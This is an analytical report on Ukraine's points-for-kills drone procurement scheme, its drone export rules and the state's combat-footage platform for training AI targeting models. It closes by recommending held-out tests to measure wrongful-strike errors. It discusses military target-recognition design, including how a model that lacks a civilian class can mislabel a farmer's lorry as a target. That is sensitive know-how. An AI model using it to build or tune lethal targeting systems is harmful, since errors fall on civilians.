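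Aborted attacks probably hurt a product's ranking. When a pilot breaks off an attack because a family has walked into view, the system records a flight without a strike. The product's score falls if the ranking uses success per flight, and doesn't rise if it uses total hits. Either way, a module that makes it easy to call off an attack looks worse than one that doesn't.

Near misses, attacks that almost struck a civilian or a friendly soldier, show up even less in such a ranking. They are the most useful evidence for a safety engineer because they are more common than deaths and a crew can report them without admitting to a death. A unit might describe a near miss in a DOT-Chain review, but only if it chose to.

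The analysts in Kyiv could collect some of this information. They already watch footage of thousands of strikes a day, and they could add a third category to "hit" and "destroyed" for strikes that look legally doubtful. In one video described by The Washington Post, a Russian soldier sees the drone at the last moment, throws his hands above his head and starts to run before the picture cuts out. A second video shows him lying motionless. The unit submitted both videos to the competition, though the newspaper could not verify them. The law forbids attacks on a soldier who has clearly surrendered, and a frightened man who runs has probably not done so, but the analysts could still record that the question arose.

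#### Problems with comparing products

Even as a measure of effectiveness, the ranking may reflect the skill of a drone's operators as much as the quality of the drone. Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* reports that units earned 914,101 points in May 2026. Two of them, a special operations centre of the Security Service and the Madyar's Birds brigade, earned 18% of the total. A module would collect many more hits if these two units preferred it than if beginners used it. A fair ranking would have to compare products flown by similar units against similar targets.

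Units buy what successful units use, and the state counts those purchases as evidence of demand. An early product can therefore keep its lead even if a later one is better or safer.

Software updates weaken the comparison further. A module's place may be based on results from a version that its maker has since replaced. Unless the data include the version number, the old version's results count toward the new version's record.

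### A worked example

Suppose two guidance modules are each used in 100 attacks. Module A achieves 60 verified hits and makes 3 wrongful strikes. Module B shows the pilot a close-up and requires a second confirmation before it attacks. Some targets escape during the delay, so it achieves only 50 verified hits, but it makes just 1 wrongful strike.

Ranked by hits, A wins by 10. If analysts mistake the wrongful strikes for valid ones, A wins by 12, with 63 against 51.

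Now suppose the ministry subtracts *k* hits for each wrongful strike. A scores 60 − 3*k* and B scores 50 − *k*, so B leads when *k* is greater than 5. The ministry should therefore buy B if it thinks one wrongful strike outweighs five hits, but a ranking by hits alone sets *k* at zero and puts A first.

The ministry can only penalise the strikes it finds out about. If it detects half of them, A loses 1.5*k* on average and B loses 0.5*k*, so *k* has to exceed 10 before B leads. In general the threshold is 5 divided by the share detected:

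| Share of wrongful strikes detected | Penalty needed for B to lead |
|---|---|
| 100% | more than 5 hits |
| 50% | more than 10 hits |
| 25% | more than 20 hits |
| 10% | more than 50 hits |

The calculation assumes that the ministry is equally likely to detect either module's errors, but B's may be easier to prove because B could save the image that the pilot confirmed. If investigators found B's one wrongful strike but only one of A's three, each module would lose *k*, and A would stay 10 ahead however large the penalty was. A penalty therefore works only if every module has to keep the same records, because otherwise it punishes the maker that keeps good ones.

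Three wrongful strikes against one is also far too small a difference to rule out chance. If the same rates continued, each module would need about 500 attacks, with 15 wrongful strikes against 5, before the difference became statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If half of the wrongful strikes went undetected, each would need about 1,000. A test range where each team gets three attempts cannot provide that many, but a popular module could be used in that many attacks within weeks. Combat data are probably the only evidence large enough to measure rare errors in real conditions, so the loss is greater if nobody records those errors.

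To match A's 60 hits, units would have to launch B 120 times, 20 more than A, but they would make 1.2 wrongful strikes instead of 3. That is about 11 extra drones for each wrongful strike prevented. In June 2025 a basic attack drone cost 1.3 points and one with a thermal camera cost 4.5, so preventing one wrongful strike would have cost between 14 and 50 points. The lower figure is slightly more than the reward for killing one infantryman. This estimate leaves out the harm a target can do if it escapes while the pilot is confirming, which could be serious when the target is a tank or a drone team.

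With a single penalty, enough hits can also make up for any number of dead civilians, which the laws of war do not allow. The ministry could avoid this by first excluding modules whose rate of wrongful strikes exceeds a set limit and then ranking the rest by hits.

### Whether the scheme raised the number of strikes

Fedorov said that raising the ePoints reward for killing an infantryman from two points to six doubled the number killed within a month (Euromaidan Press, citing Politico). According to The Guardian, drone teams in the scheme killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice as many as in October 2024, partly because a further increase had doubled the reward. The President of Ukraine (2026) gave a figure of 35,000 for December 2025.

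Recorded hits have risen too. Drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, an average of about 68,000 a month. The monthly figure was 105,800 in January 2026 and almost two and a half times that in October.

It is difficult to tell how much of this the points caused. Ukraine also had more drones each month, and Russia was sending small groups of infantry across open ground. The Washington Post notes that Russian losses tend to rise in autumn and winter, when there is less cover. Comparing September with the previous October removes most of the seasonal effect, but not the effects of more drones or Russian tactics. The figures come from officials who run the scheme or fight the war. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told the newspaper that the figures don't separate the dead from the wounded.

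Points also give crews a reason to record hits they would once have left unrecorded, so the count would have gone up even if crews had hit no more targets than before. A soldier called Dymytro told the BBC that some units attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Averre adds that a hit doesn't necessarily mean the target was destroyed.

Judging by the ministry's own figures, the number of hits is also a poor guide to the damage to Russian infantry. By mid-November 2026 the ministry had counted more than 320,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously injured that year, or about 30,000 a month. That is fewer than in December 2025, although monthly hits had more than doubled since January. Crews may have been hitting more lorries, depots and drones, or Russia may have been exposing fewer men.

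There is better evidence that points change what crews aim at. Shevko reports that when an infantryman was worth few points, some crews chased armoured vehicles while infantry came dangerously close. The commander-in-chief discussed the problem with leading drone commanders, and one of these meetings led to the increase to six points. In *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), the analyst Stepanenko said soldiers now had an incentive to target barracks, infrastructure and lorries more than 100 kilometres behind the front. She called the scheme one of several factors in Ukraine's recent momentum.

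The ministry knows when it changed each target type's point value, so it could test its claims properly by checking whether hits on that type rose more than hits on types whose value stayed the same. If officials are right that a few points can redirect hundreds of units, offering a few points for caution should also change how units behave.

### Killing for points

Many people find the scheme repellent. Stun, a drone commander in the Achilles regiment, called it "a brutal game" that turned human lives into points. Dymytro told the BBC that it came from a twisted habit of turning everything into profit, even death. When Barker asked Fedorov whether the competition was dehumanising, he replied, "What is inhumane is starting a full-scale war in the 21st century." That is a fair judgement of Russia, but it doesn't answer the question, because a country defending itself can still encourage bad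 habits in its soldiers.

The better answer from officials is that drones are scarce and should go to units that use them well. Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands Achilles, estimated that Ukraine needed at least 50,000 attack drones a month against infantry alone. If one unit hits with half its drones and another with a tenth, moving 100 drones to the more accurate unit yields 40 more hits. Volodymyr, a soldier in the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, told the BBC that the scheme was a way to replace the equipment his side lost.

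That answer holds only if the score reflects skill. A pilot in the 152nd Brigade compared the scheme to football's Premier League, in which clubs that start without money never catch up. A unit needs drones to earn the points that buy more drones. It also needs a second drone to film the result. A crew that flies a drone 15 kilometres behind Russian lines may get no credit because nobody can confirm the hit. A developer asked Shevko what would happen if a quiet sector that had earned few points came under attack.

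The damage is limited because most drones don't come from the scheme. In June 2025 it supplied only 20% of the drones in many units. Fedorov has said that these deliveries come on top of central supply, so the ministry can still equip a unit that scores badly. Canada launched a marketplace modelled on Brave1 Market in July 2026, but its defence department told Kryzhanivska that it would not adopt any system of points.

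Competition is most worrying when it makes crews hurry. By autumn 2025, Russian vehicles had become so rare that when one appeared there was "basically a line of drones waiting to strike it", a pilot called Red told Barker. Another team once hit an armoured vehicle before his team could, and his team burned the log raft it was towing, which earned nothing. A pilot who takes five more seconds to check a target may lose it to a crew that doesn't. The hypothetical module B would then lose more than 10 hits, and units would have a reason to stop buying it.

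Reconnaissance units face a similar temptation because they earn points when they mark a target on the map for another unit to hit. The Geneva Call booklet recommends confirming a target from two independent sources, but both units gain if the target turns out to be valid, and neither earns anything for reporting that it isn't.

Commanders insist that orders come before points. Fedorenko told The Guardian that his pilots sometimes have to destroy low-value targets because the battle requires it. Another commander, Andriy Poltoratskyi, said that the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive. But Shevko found that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours, which Fedorenko blamed on selfish commanders rather than the scheme. Fedorenko said that when his regiment and a National Guard brigade destroyed three vehicles together, each commander urged the other to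 take the credit for a disputed one. If the ministry split the points between all the units that took part in an attack, crews would have less reason to race each other, and cooperation would depend less on commanders' willingness to give up credit.

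## What makers earn from: capped profits, investors and exports

A maker that wins orders through its combat record can use the money to add autonomy, test its drones more thoroughly or cut its price. Ukraine caps profits on state orders, which leaves less money for any of these and gives investors and foreign customers more influence over which it chooses.

### Who earns the money

Ukrainian firms produced about $6.3 billion worth of drones in 2025, 137% more than in 2024, according to a March 2026 investor report by the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics. The institute counted at least 150 drone companies, while Fedorov's figure of more than 500 includes small workshops.

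If 150 firms shared the output equally, each would account for $42 million. Most earn much less because the leading producers take a large share of the revenue, although the institute gives no figures for individual firms. Many firms make similar small attack drones and compete hard on price. A few proven models account for most of the heavier bomber drones.

| Source of money | Amount | Period |
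|---|---|---|
| Drone output | $6.3 billion | 2025 |
| Foreign funding for Ukraine's whole defence industry | $6.1 billion | 2025 |
| State-subsidised loans to defence firms | about $160 million | up to February 2026 |
| Disclosed investments and grants together | about $129 million | 2025 |
| Brave1 grants | over $60 million | 2025 |

These amounts overlap, since foreign governments pay for some of the drones and the $129 million includes grants, but makers clearly earn most of their money from sales. Brave1 supported more than 600 companies with an average of about $100,000 each. That is far more than the $22,000 per grant that CSIS found in 2024, but the total is still only about 1% of the value of drone output. The ethical conditions attached to these grants are therefore still backed by little money.

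Foreign governments have much more leverage. Their funding grew tenfold from 2024 to 2025, and some pay Ukrainian makers directly to equip Ukrainian forces. They could make evidence about wrongful strikes a condition of payment, but the institute mentions no such condition in its description of this funding.

### Why investors prefer software

Brave1's grants alone exceeded $60 million, so private investors probably supplied less than $70 million of the $129 million. The true figure may be higher because firms keep some deals secret. The largest investments went to AI and software companies. Investors see software as less risky than hardware and less exposed to export bans, and many are reluctant to fund weapons manufacturing.

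The export advantage is smaller for guidance software than for most other software. The KSE Institute points out that this software is often built into a drone or module that is itself subject to export controls.

Swarmer, a Ukrainian firm whose software coordinates groups of up to 25 drones, raised $125,000 in 2023, $2.7 million in 2024 and $15 million in 2025. The 2025 round was the largest any Ukrainian defence technology company had disclosed. In February 2026 Swarmer filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in New York. The institute says Swarmer's platform leaves all life-or-death decisions to people, but Swarmer still sells it as a way to hand more tasks to software. The investment also paid for tests, which are expensive because testing a swarm can use up five to ten times as many drones as testing single drones.

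Banks appear more willing to lend for equipment and buildings than for software or research. Infozahyst, which makes electronic warfare systems, reports that Ukrainian banks have little experience of assessing software costs and that research loans are hard to get. An ammunition maker, however, borrowed at 5% a year, about a fifth of the usual rate, and bought equipment and a new building.

This split probably encourages guidance firms to stay separate from drone makers and sell modules for many drones. Nobody seems to have studied whether it does, but the institute describes standalone modules as a main industry trend. It also warns that they are far from "plug-and-play". Software written for one camera or onboard computer may need months of rework for another, so some firms, such as Buntar, develop the aircraft and the software together. A module firm gains sales from each drone model it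 adds, but must test its module with each one.

The institute advises investors to look for target recognition, swarm coordination, automated interception and software that can give a drone a new task in flight. It tells them to check field tests, feedback from soldiers and mission logs. Investors who read those logs closely might find attacks on the wrong target, but the institute doesn't advise them to ask for an error rate.

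Commercial competition may still improve target recognition. Early modules often lose a vehicle that passes behind an obstacle and treat it as a new object when it reappears. Newer ones can keep track of it, and developers are now focusing on software that can identify the kind of target it is following. Investment in this software could prevent wrongful strikes, but it could also give drones a capability they need to choose targets without a pilot.

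### What the profit cap rewards

Since 2023, Ukraine has let drone makers earn a profit of up to 25% of production cost on state orders, according to Laichter's *Why Ukraine’s fast-track arms export plan remains stuck on paper* (2026). Babel's *Simplified projectile production and defense procurement through Prozorro* reported that makers that earned more had to explain their prices, and could then repay the difference or supply more drones.

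If a drone costs $400 to make, the maker is allowed to earn $100 and charge $500. If it costs $500, the maker is allowed to earn $125 and charge $625. Profit is a fifth of the price in both cases, but the maker earns $25 more on the more expensive drone. Without competition, a maker would therefore have little reason to cut costs. It would even gain from spending more on safety tests, as long as the tests counted as a production cost and the state accepted the higher price.

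It is unclear whether makers can count safety testing as a permitted cost, because the published accounts of the pricing rules don't mention it. They do mention loan interest. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Drone and EW equipment manufacturers are now allowed by the government* announced that makers could include loan costs in their contract prices, and Ukrainian News Agency's *Government allows drone and EW manufacturers to include interest on loans* gives a limit of 10% of the cost. If the government had to add interest by name, officials may read the list of permitted costs narrowly. Tests that the contract requires would probably count anyway, because the maker can't deliver without them. Tests that a maker chooses to add, such as 300 extra runs past civilian lorries, are more doubtful.

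Suppose those runs add $20 to the cost of a $400 drone.

| Situation | Price | Profit per drone |
|---|---|---|
| No extra tests | $500 | $100 |
| Tests count as production cost and the state pays the higher price | $525 | $105 |
| Tests don't count as production cost | $500 | $80 |
| Tests count, but competitors keep the price at $500 | $500 | $80 |

The maker gains $5 in the best case and loses $20 in the other two. A cautious firm that didn't know which case applied would probably skip the tests.

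The cost of testing per drone also depends heavily on volume. If a full set of tests cost $50,000, it would add $1 to the cost of each of the 50,000 modules that NORDA had supplied by the end of 2025. But in June 2026 an army unit contracted to buy 55 small attack drones at about $513 each, Laichter reported. At the maximum profit, their maker would earn about $5,600 on the order. A successful module firm could afford required tests much more easily than a small workshop could.

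One existing rule that could help lets the state raise the price once after signing a contract, by up to 20%, if it has asked for a technical change that improves results, according to UNN's *Ukraine changed the rules for drone and EW procurement contracts*. A state customer who wanted a more reliable abort command could therefore pay up to $100 more for a $500 drone. A maker that added the command without being asked could not claim the increase. Officials might also not accept that a feature that prevents some strikes "improves results".

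TAF Industries, a large drone maker, told the Kyiv Independent that a margin of around 25% limits how much it can reinvest. That is probably true, but firms wouldn't necessarily spend the extra money from a higher cap on safety. A ranking based on hits would give them more reason to spend it on range or guidance.

### Tenders and the cheapest bid

In June 2026 Fedorov announced that drone purchases would move to open tenders that summer. He cited a competitive purchase of artillery shells that had saved over 16%, according to Melnychenko's *Drone procurement will switch to open tenders as early as this summer*. A similar saving would reduce the price of a $500 drone to $420. With costs of $400, the maker would earn $20, and the extra tests in the example would use up the full $20.

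The Defence Procurement Agency opened its first tenders based on technical specifications in August. Черненко (2026) reported in *В Україні оголосили перші тендери на закупівлі дронів deep strike* that they covered long-range drones and fibre-optic drones. Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable that carries the pilot's commands and the video.

The fibre-optic tender quickly led to a dispute about quality. NAUDI, an association of Ukrainian arms makers, warned that favouring the cheapest offers could send defective drones worth tens of billions of hryvnias to the front, RBC-Ukraine reported. It asked for new technical requirements and mandatory quality control, according to OBOZ.UA. Some makers would benefit from rules that excluded cheaper rivals, so the warning is not impartial. The agency replied that codification already checks the quality of the fibre, LB.ua reported. That answer was weak,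 because codification of tactical drones now rests largely on the maker's own documents.

Poor target recognition is easier to hide than a poor cable, which the pilot notices when the picture is lost. A firm that spends money on reducing recognition errors has to bid higher or accept less profit. If the specification requires every bidder to show an error rate below a set limit, the careful firm no longer has this disadvantage.

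Tenders don't automatically favour autonomy either. A bidder has no reason to include an expensive search function that the specification doesn't ask for. The state can also buy resistance to jamming without adding autonomy, by choosing fibre-optic drones. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment.

#### Corruption risks

The ranking by combat data responded to a finding by NACP, the anti-corruption agency, that officials had too much discretion and paid too little attention to how well drones worked in battle. A tender shifts some of that discretion to whoever writes the specification. LB.ua reported that the drone maker General Cherry alleged the procurement agency might have tailored the fibre-optic specification to one product, and called the procedure illegal. Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, accused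 the company of trying to wreck the tender. The ministry decided to go ahead. One maker took its complaint about the tender to the national anti-corruption bureau, according to RBC-Ukraine. The ministry's anti-corruption council said in late August that it had no direct evidence of violations so far, according to RBC-Ukraine's *У галузі заявляють про оборонні закупівлі поза Prozorro*.

The risk is real even if these allegations prove wrong. Радіо Свобода's *НАБУ і САП завершили розслідування щодо розтрати 254 мільйонів гривень* reports that in October investigators completed a separate case about the suspected embezzlement of 254 million hryvnias through contracts for more than 5,000 drones.

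Distrust of specifications could also make safety rules harder to introduce. If the ministry required an abort command that only two firms offered, the others could call it a favour to those two. The ministry could reduce this problem by announcing the requirement months ahead and describing what the drone must do, without prescribing a design.

### The export procedure

A maker that earns little at home may hope to earn more abroad. On 1 July 2026 the Cabinet adopted Resolution 875, which created a faster route for exporting weapons, dual-use goods and military technology during martial law. CMS's *Ukraine* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign buyers, and a summary by another firm, Baker McKenzie, set out the main conditions:

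- The ministry must have codified the product or accepted it into service. Technologies are also eligible.
- The contract must be worth at least 15 million hryvnias, or about $335,000. Components have no minimum.
- The buyer's country must have a "Drone Deal", an agreement with Ukraine to cooperate on drones or other defence technology. The foreign ministry updates the list of eligible states every quarter. Sales to other states need approval from an interagency commission.
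- The importing state must guarantee that nobody will re-export the goods or pass on the technology without Ukraine's written consent. CMS describes these guarantees as a general requirement, while Baker McKenzie mentions them only for technology.
- A state that receives technology must also guarantee that its firms will make only the agreed quantities and tell Ukraine about any modifications, including changes to software.

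The last guarantee is striking because the published rules for Ukrainian makers contain so little about software updates. Its purpose seems commercial, since Ukraine wants to benefit from foreign improvements to its technology. But it shows that the government can demand notice of software changes.

The number of eligible states remains uncertain. President Zelensky said in June that at least 27 countries were taking part in the Drone Deal, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine approves mechanism for partner countries to procure Ukrainian weapons*. At the end of that month, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence listed concluded agreements with the Netherlands, Lithuania and Latvia in *The government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal*, and said Denmark was also implementing the framework.

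The defence ministry keeps a second list, of critical products whose export could weaken Ukraine's defence. Chambers' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies* describes these exports as prohibited, whereas Baker McKenzie says the commission may still consider them. The state can also refuse a permit because its own forces need the product, but it then has 30 days to sign a contract to buy it. After that, it can't refuse the same export for that reason again.

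Officials have 30 days to decide on an application. If the security service or an intelligence agency doesn't reply within 15 days, its silence counts as consent. *Ukraine’s wartime arms exports*, an analysis by the Ukrainian anti-corruption watchdog NAKO, adds that officials must now give specific reasons for a refusal.

The state can suspend a permit if the maker fails to fulfil its Ukrainian contracts. It can cancel one for false information, for a breach of sanctions, the permit or the guarantees, or for a risk of unauthorised re-export. It can also cancel one if the buyer might use the product against Ukraine's security interests or international obligations.

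#### Does autonomy affect a permit?

Export permits apparently don't depend on a drone's autonomy level, human control over strikes or the accuracy of target recognition, since none of these four accounts mentions such a condition. The ministry could put a module on the critical list, but that list protects Ukraine's own defence, and the most autonomous products might appear there because they are valuable. The state might also cancel a permit over international obligations if a buyer used a drone unlawfully, but the drone would already be abroad by then.

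Codification doesn't require evidence of how a drone tells targets apart, so a drone that searches for its own targets could in principle receive a permit on the same terms as one that a pilot steers to impact.

#### What the fee does to a sale

The exporter pays the state 20% of the value of a finished product or technology and 30% of the value of components. According to Chambers, the exporter must pay before officials decide on the permit and gets no refund if they refuse it.

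At the highest price the profit cap allows, a 20% fee would take the whole profit. A drone that costs $400 to make and sells for $500 would incur a $100 fee. Tetiana Uzhvii, head of export at the drone maker BlueBird Tech, also warned Laichter that the charge could consume a company's entire profit. A guidance module that costs $400 to make and sells as a component for $500 would incur a 30% fee, or $150, and its maker would lose $50. If the maker could license the software as a technology instead, the fee would fall to 20%, which is another small advantage for software.

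Exports therefore make sense mainly where foreign customers pay much more. Laichter found that the Pentagon had set a price of $4,500 for drones with key specifications similar to those of the $513 model. A 20% fee on the full American price would still leave $3,600, which could pay for a great deal of testing. Foreign armies with their own weapons reviews might ask for that testing, but they might equally pay more for autonomy.

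#### Exports so far

The new route had produced no permits by early October 2026, three months after its launch, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026). In September the export control service told the Kyiv Independent that it had no mechanisms to implement the procedure. The lists of eligible countries and critical products were unfinished. Ihor Fomenko, who heads an association of more than 700 defence companies, mainly blamed the advance payment, UNN reported. He proposed a fee of 5–7% for drones, payable after delivery.

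Some exports have gone through the older route, which can take up to 90 days. A commission of 17 officials reviews applications before the export control service makes the final decision, according to Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. sk.ua's *Ukraine launches controlled arms exports* reports that the commission resumed work in February and soon approved its first licences. *Kyiv Clears First Official Export of Combat Drones* (Hrazhdan, 2026) reports that in July the firm F-Drones received the first permit to export finished combat drones, which covered shipment to the United States. The company had a contract for 2,000 drones, and its permit predated the new rules, according to a DeepState report.

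*Exports under special supervision* (2026), an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW, warns that tying exports to agreements between states could favour firms close to the authorities and concentrate the market. A more concentrated industry would be easier to supervise, but OSW considers the large number of independent makers one of the industry's main strengths.

### Which way the incentives push

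Nobody has seriously studied how makers divide their money between autonomy and testing, so their motives can only be inferred from what earns them money. Private investment probably does the most to encourage autonomy, because investors favour software that takes over tasks from pilots. This investment is small compared with sales, but it matters most to young firms that develop such software before they have many orders.

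Almost every customer will pay for a drone that reliably reaches the target its pilot marked, because a miss wastes money and may endanger the crew, but few have a financial reason to pay for software that reliably avoids hitting the wrong target. Foreign governments could create that reason, both as buyers and as funders of Ukrainian orders.

The profit cap and subsidised loans seem neither to encourage nor discourage autonomy, because they support spending on a new search function as much as spending on a new workshop. Tenders discourage firms from spending on anything the specification doesn't require. At present that probably includes most tests of whether a weapon picks the wrong targets, but the ministry could reverse the effect by requiring these tests from every bidder.

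## Shared battlefield data as a means of control

Recognition software needs training data, and the Ukrainian state has more labelled footage of this war than any small firm could collect. In August 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced that Ukrainian makers could train their models on its combat footage in Avengers Labs, a platform from the team behind the DELTA battle management software. The platform gives the ministry a chance to influence models during development, before certification or bidding. So far the ministry has used the platform mainly to make drones more autonomous.

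### Why makers want the state's footage

To train a recognition model, people first draw a box around each object of interest in a set of video frames and label it, for example as "tank". The model then predicts boxes and labels for the same frames, and the training software adjusts the model wherever its predictions differ from the human ones. With enough frames from different seasons, heights and cameras, the model can also find tanks in pictures that nobody has labelled.

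Avengers Labs has 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding more. Private companies would find it "virtually impossible" to build a dataset of this scale and quality, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The ministry is promoting its own product, but a rough calculation supports its claim. If labelling takes 30 seconds a frame, 5 million frames take about 42,000 hours, or 21 years of full-time work for one person. A firm with eight staff, like NORDA Dynamics in 2024, would need more than two and a half years with everyone labelling full time. The footage is also hard to get. It comes from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, and a small firm may work with only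 a few units.

Makers can still train AI software without Avengers Labs. X-Drone had trained software to find oil tanks by 2025, before the platform opened to companies. By the end of September 2026, more than 30 Ukrainian firms were training models on the platform, and three of the resulting products were in combat use, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs* (2026). Units use over 70 AI systems, so most of the AI software at the front probably came from outside the platform. That may change, because the ministry had announced access only seven weeks before the end of September.

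More firms use the Brave1 Dataroom, a second state platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir. Over 100 companies were training models there by June 2026. The platform holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shaheds, and its first purpose is to help interceptors find and destroy drones on their own, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Avengers Labs matters more for civilians because its images also include ground targets.

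### What Resolution 310 requires

The legal basis for Avengers Labs is Resolution 310, which the Cabinet adopted on 12 March 2026. It lets makers use the ministry's software to train, configure, test and assess AI models. Asters describes the procedure:

1. The firm has to qualify. Suppliers to the ministry, contractors under state defence contracts and companies that the state considers critical to the armed forces can all apply. So can firms in the electronic register of bidders and contractors, which means that a start-up may not need a contract first.
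2. It sends the ministry a letter in any form, with details of the company and its head, proof that it qualifies, and confirmation that it has no links with Russia and is not under sanctions.
3. The ministry reviews the proposal within 30 days.
4. If the firm meets the requirements, the ministry starts the process of signing an access agreement.

The agreement must state the territory and period of permitted use, the price, the rules on confidentiality and subcontractors, and a way to settle disputes. It must also state how the ministry will monitor compliance with the access conditions and who is liable for a breach. The permission is non-exclusive, and Ukrainian firms get it for free.

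This agreement is a stronger tool than a maker's quality certificate because it includes monitoring and liability. The ministry can also set the agreement's conditions, whereas a certificate covers only what the maker chose to declare. But the review examines the applicant, not what its drone will do. Asters lists no required term on autonomy levels, false recognition or human approval of strikes, and no signed agreement appears to be public.

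The ministry could probably add such terms without asking the Cabinet to amend the resolution, since the list of required terms is not exhaustive. When the ministry codifies a product after a combat trial, it is banned from requesting extra documents from the maker, but Asters reports no such ban here. The obstacle seems to be the ministry's aims. When Fedorov announced the resolution, he said that "the future of warfare belongs to autonomous systems" and that the task was to make drones more autonomous, so that they could detect targets faster and help inform decisions.

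### Access for Britain and Denmark

The resolution also allows the ministry to open its software to foreign defence authorities under a treaty or an access agreement. It excludes the aggressor state and any state that has serious weaknesses in its controls on money laundering and terrorist financing, is under EU restrictions on transfers of military goods, or is on Ukraine's list of offshore zones. Partners don't have to show that they limit or review autonomous weapons.

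Britain became the first foreign partner when it signed an agreement on 24 August 2026. Averre reported that 92 British companies applied and 12 got access. The British defence ministry ran the competition, but proposals had to meet the requirements of both ministries, and each winner had to pass Ukrainian export control before using the platform. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the frames are anonymised and delayed to protect soldiers still fighting, and that the companies cannot download them.

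The competition asked for models that help drones work with poor radio links or without satellite navigation, and the partnership's priority is software for swarms. A drone that works better without a link also does more without human control, unless a pilot has already marked its target. Ukraine is therefore using its data to attract foreign firms to develop the kind of software that it most needs to control under its policy on human decisions.

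The British work extends beyond drones. One pilot project uses Ukrainian data and turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect military bases from spies and protesters, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*. The government suggests that airports and prisons could use the technology later. Asters does not list the purpose of use among the terms that an access agreement must contain, so the ministry has to add any limits on purpose itself.

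Denmark followed in November. The Danish Defence AI Centre, part of the country's Defence Command, may train, fine-tune and evaluate models inside the platform and use the results to develop its own military products, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). Danish companies and research institutions may join later. B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) reported that the two countries want models both their armed forces can use, but that the Danish ministry has not said which military tasks the models will perform. If one of these models is used in a Danish drone, Danish officials will decide how much the drone does on its own, and Denmark will have to conduct its own legal weapons review.

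### The Defence AI Centre A1

The purpose of the ministry's Defence AI Centre A1 is to speed up the military's adoption of AI, according to LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* (2026), the Ukrainian version of an interview with the centre's head, Danylo Tsvyok. He calls AI Ukraine's asymmetric answer to an enemy with greater numbers. The centre may therefore be less suited to writing conditions for makers than it seems.

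Tsvyok told Reuters in June that he expected a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continued. The side with more data and better analysis would have the advantage, according to ForUA's *Штучний інтелект сформує нову модель ведення війни* (2026). Tsvyok wants a single system that gives recommendations to everyone from frontline soldiers to the top command. He favours keeping a human in the loop for now but allows exceptions.

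People would still make the decisions in such a system, but more often by accepting or rejecting what the software proposed. A drone's autonomy level could stay the same while software elsewhere picked most of its targets for a commander to approve. Limits that apply only to the drone would not cover that software.

The centre appears only to develop and advise. No published account describes it as having the power to refuse a product, set a maximum error rate or order a maker to change its software. Under Resolution 310 the ministry signs the access agreements, and a different body, the Centre for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies, built the platform. Tsvyok's staff could draft requirements for the ministry to adopt, and they probably understand the software better than most officials. But the centre's job is to get AI to the front quickly, so it would be an awkward choice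 to decide which AI to keep from the front. An outside reviewer, like the anti-corruption agency that improved the rules on combat trials, would have less reason to approve everything.

### How labels limit what a model can tell apart

Whoever chooses the labels decides which distinctions a model learns. The ministry says its dataset includes tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets. It does not mention classes for civilian vehicles, civilians on foot or Ukraine's own forces. The published list describes targets, so it may be incomplete, but it shows what the ministry wants makers to know about.

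A model might label an object in a picture as a tank, an army lorry or background, which means nothing of interest. Many models calculate a raw score for each label and turn the scores into percentages that add up to 100. For a label with raw score *s*, the model divides e^*s* by the sum of the exponentials of all the labels' scores.

A farmer's lorry now drives into view. It looks more like an army lorry than like a tank or an empty field, so "army lorry" gets the highest score. The table shows invented scores for this example before and after the developers add a class for civilian lorries.

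| Answer | Raw score | Without a civilian class | With a civilian class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 0 | 4% | 1% |
| Army lorry | 3 | 84% | 26% |
| Background | 1 | 11% | 3% |
| Civilian lorry | 4 | not available | 70% |

If the module outlines a target whenever the percentage exceeds 80, the first model outlines the farmer's lorry and the second does not. The first model's 84% looks like confidence, but it means only that "army lorry" fits better than the two alternatives. (Retraining would also change the other raw scores, which the example keeps fixed.)

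A model without a civilian class can still learn to ignore civilian lorries, because the training software treats those left unboxed in the training frames as background. This works only if the frames contain enough of them, and footage from a front that most civilians have left probably contains few. The ministry could collect more examples by flying the same drones over ordinary roads far from the fighting and labelling the traffic.

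Civilian labels are just as important for measuring errors. If the model mistakes a farmer's lorry for a target, a test without these labels may record the same false alarm as it would for a bush or a shadow. The ministry could then know that the model raises a false alarm in 2% of frames, but not whether the cause is usually a bush or a family car.

Adding more classes can't settle every case. A soldier may drive a civilian car, and a class for surrendering soldiers would need many examples, but surrenders are rare and varied.

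### A secret test inside the platform

The ministry could test each maker's finished model on images it has held back from training and record the errors. Avengers Labs suits this well, because it already has evaluation tools and makers never receive the images. The published rules neither require such a test nor set a pass mark.

The ministry should test models on whole flights that it has kept out of the training data. Five million frames from tens of thousands of flights means roughly 50 to 500 frames per flight, and many of them will be nearly identical. If one frame of a tank is in the training set and the next is in the test, a model can do well by matching a picture it has practically seen already. The ministry should also limit the number of attempts and replace the test images regularly, because a maker that can try hundreds of versions will eventually find one that suits that particular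 test.

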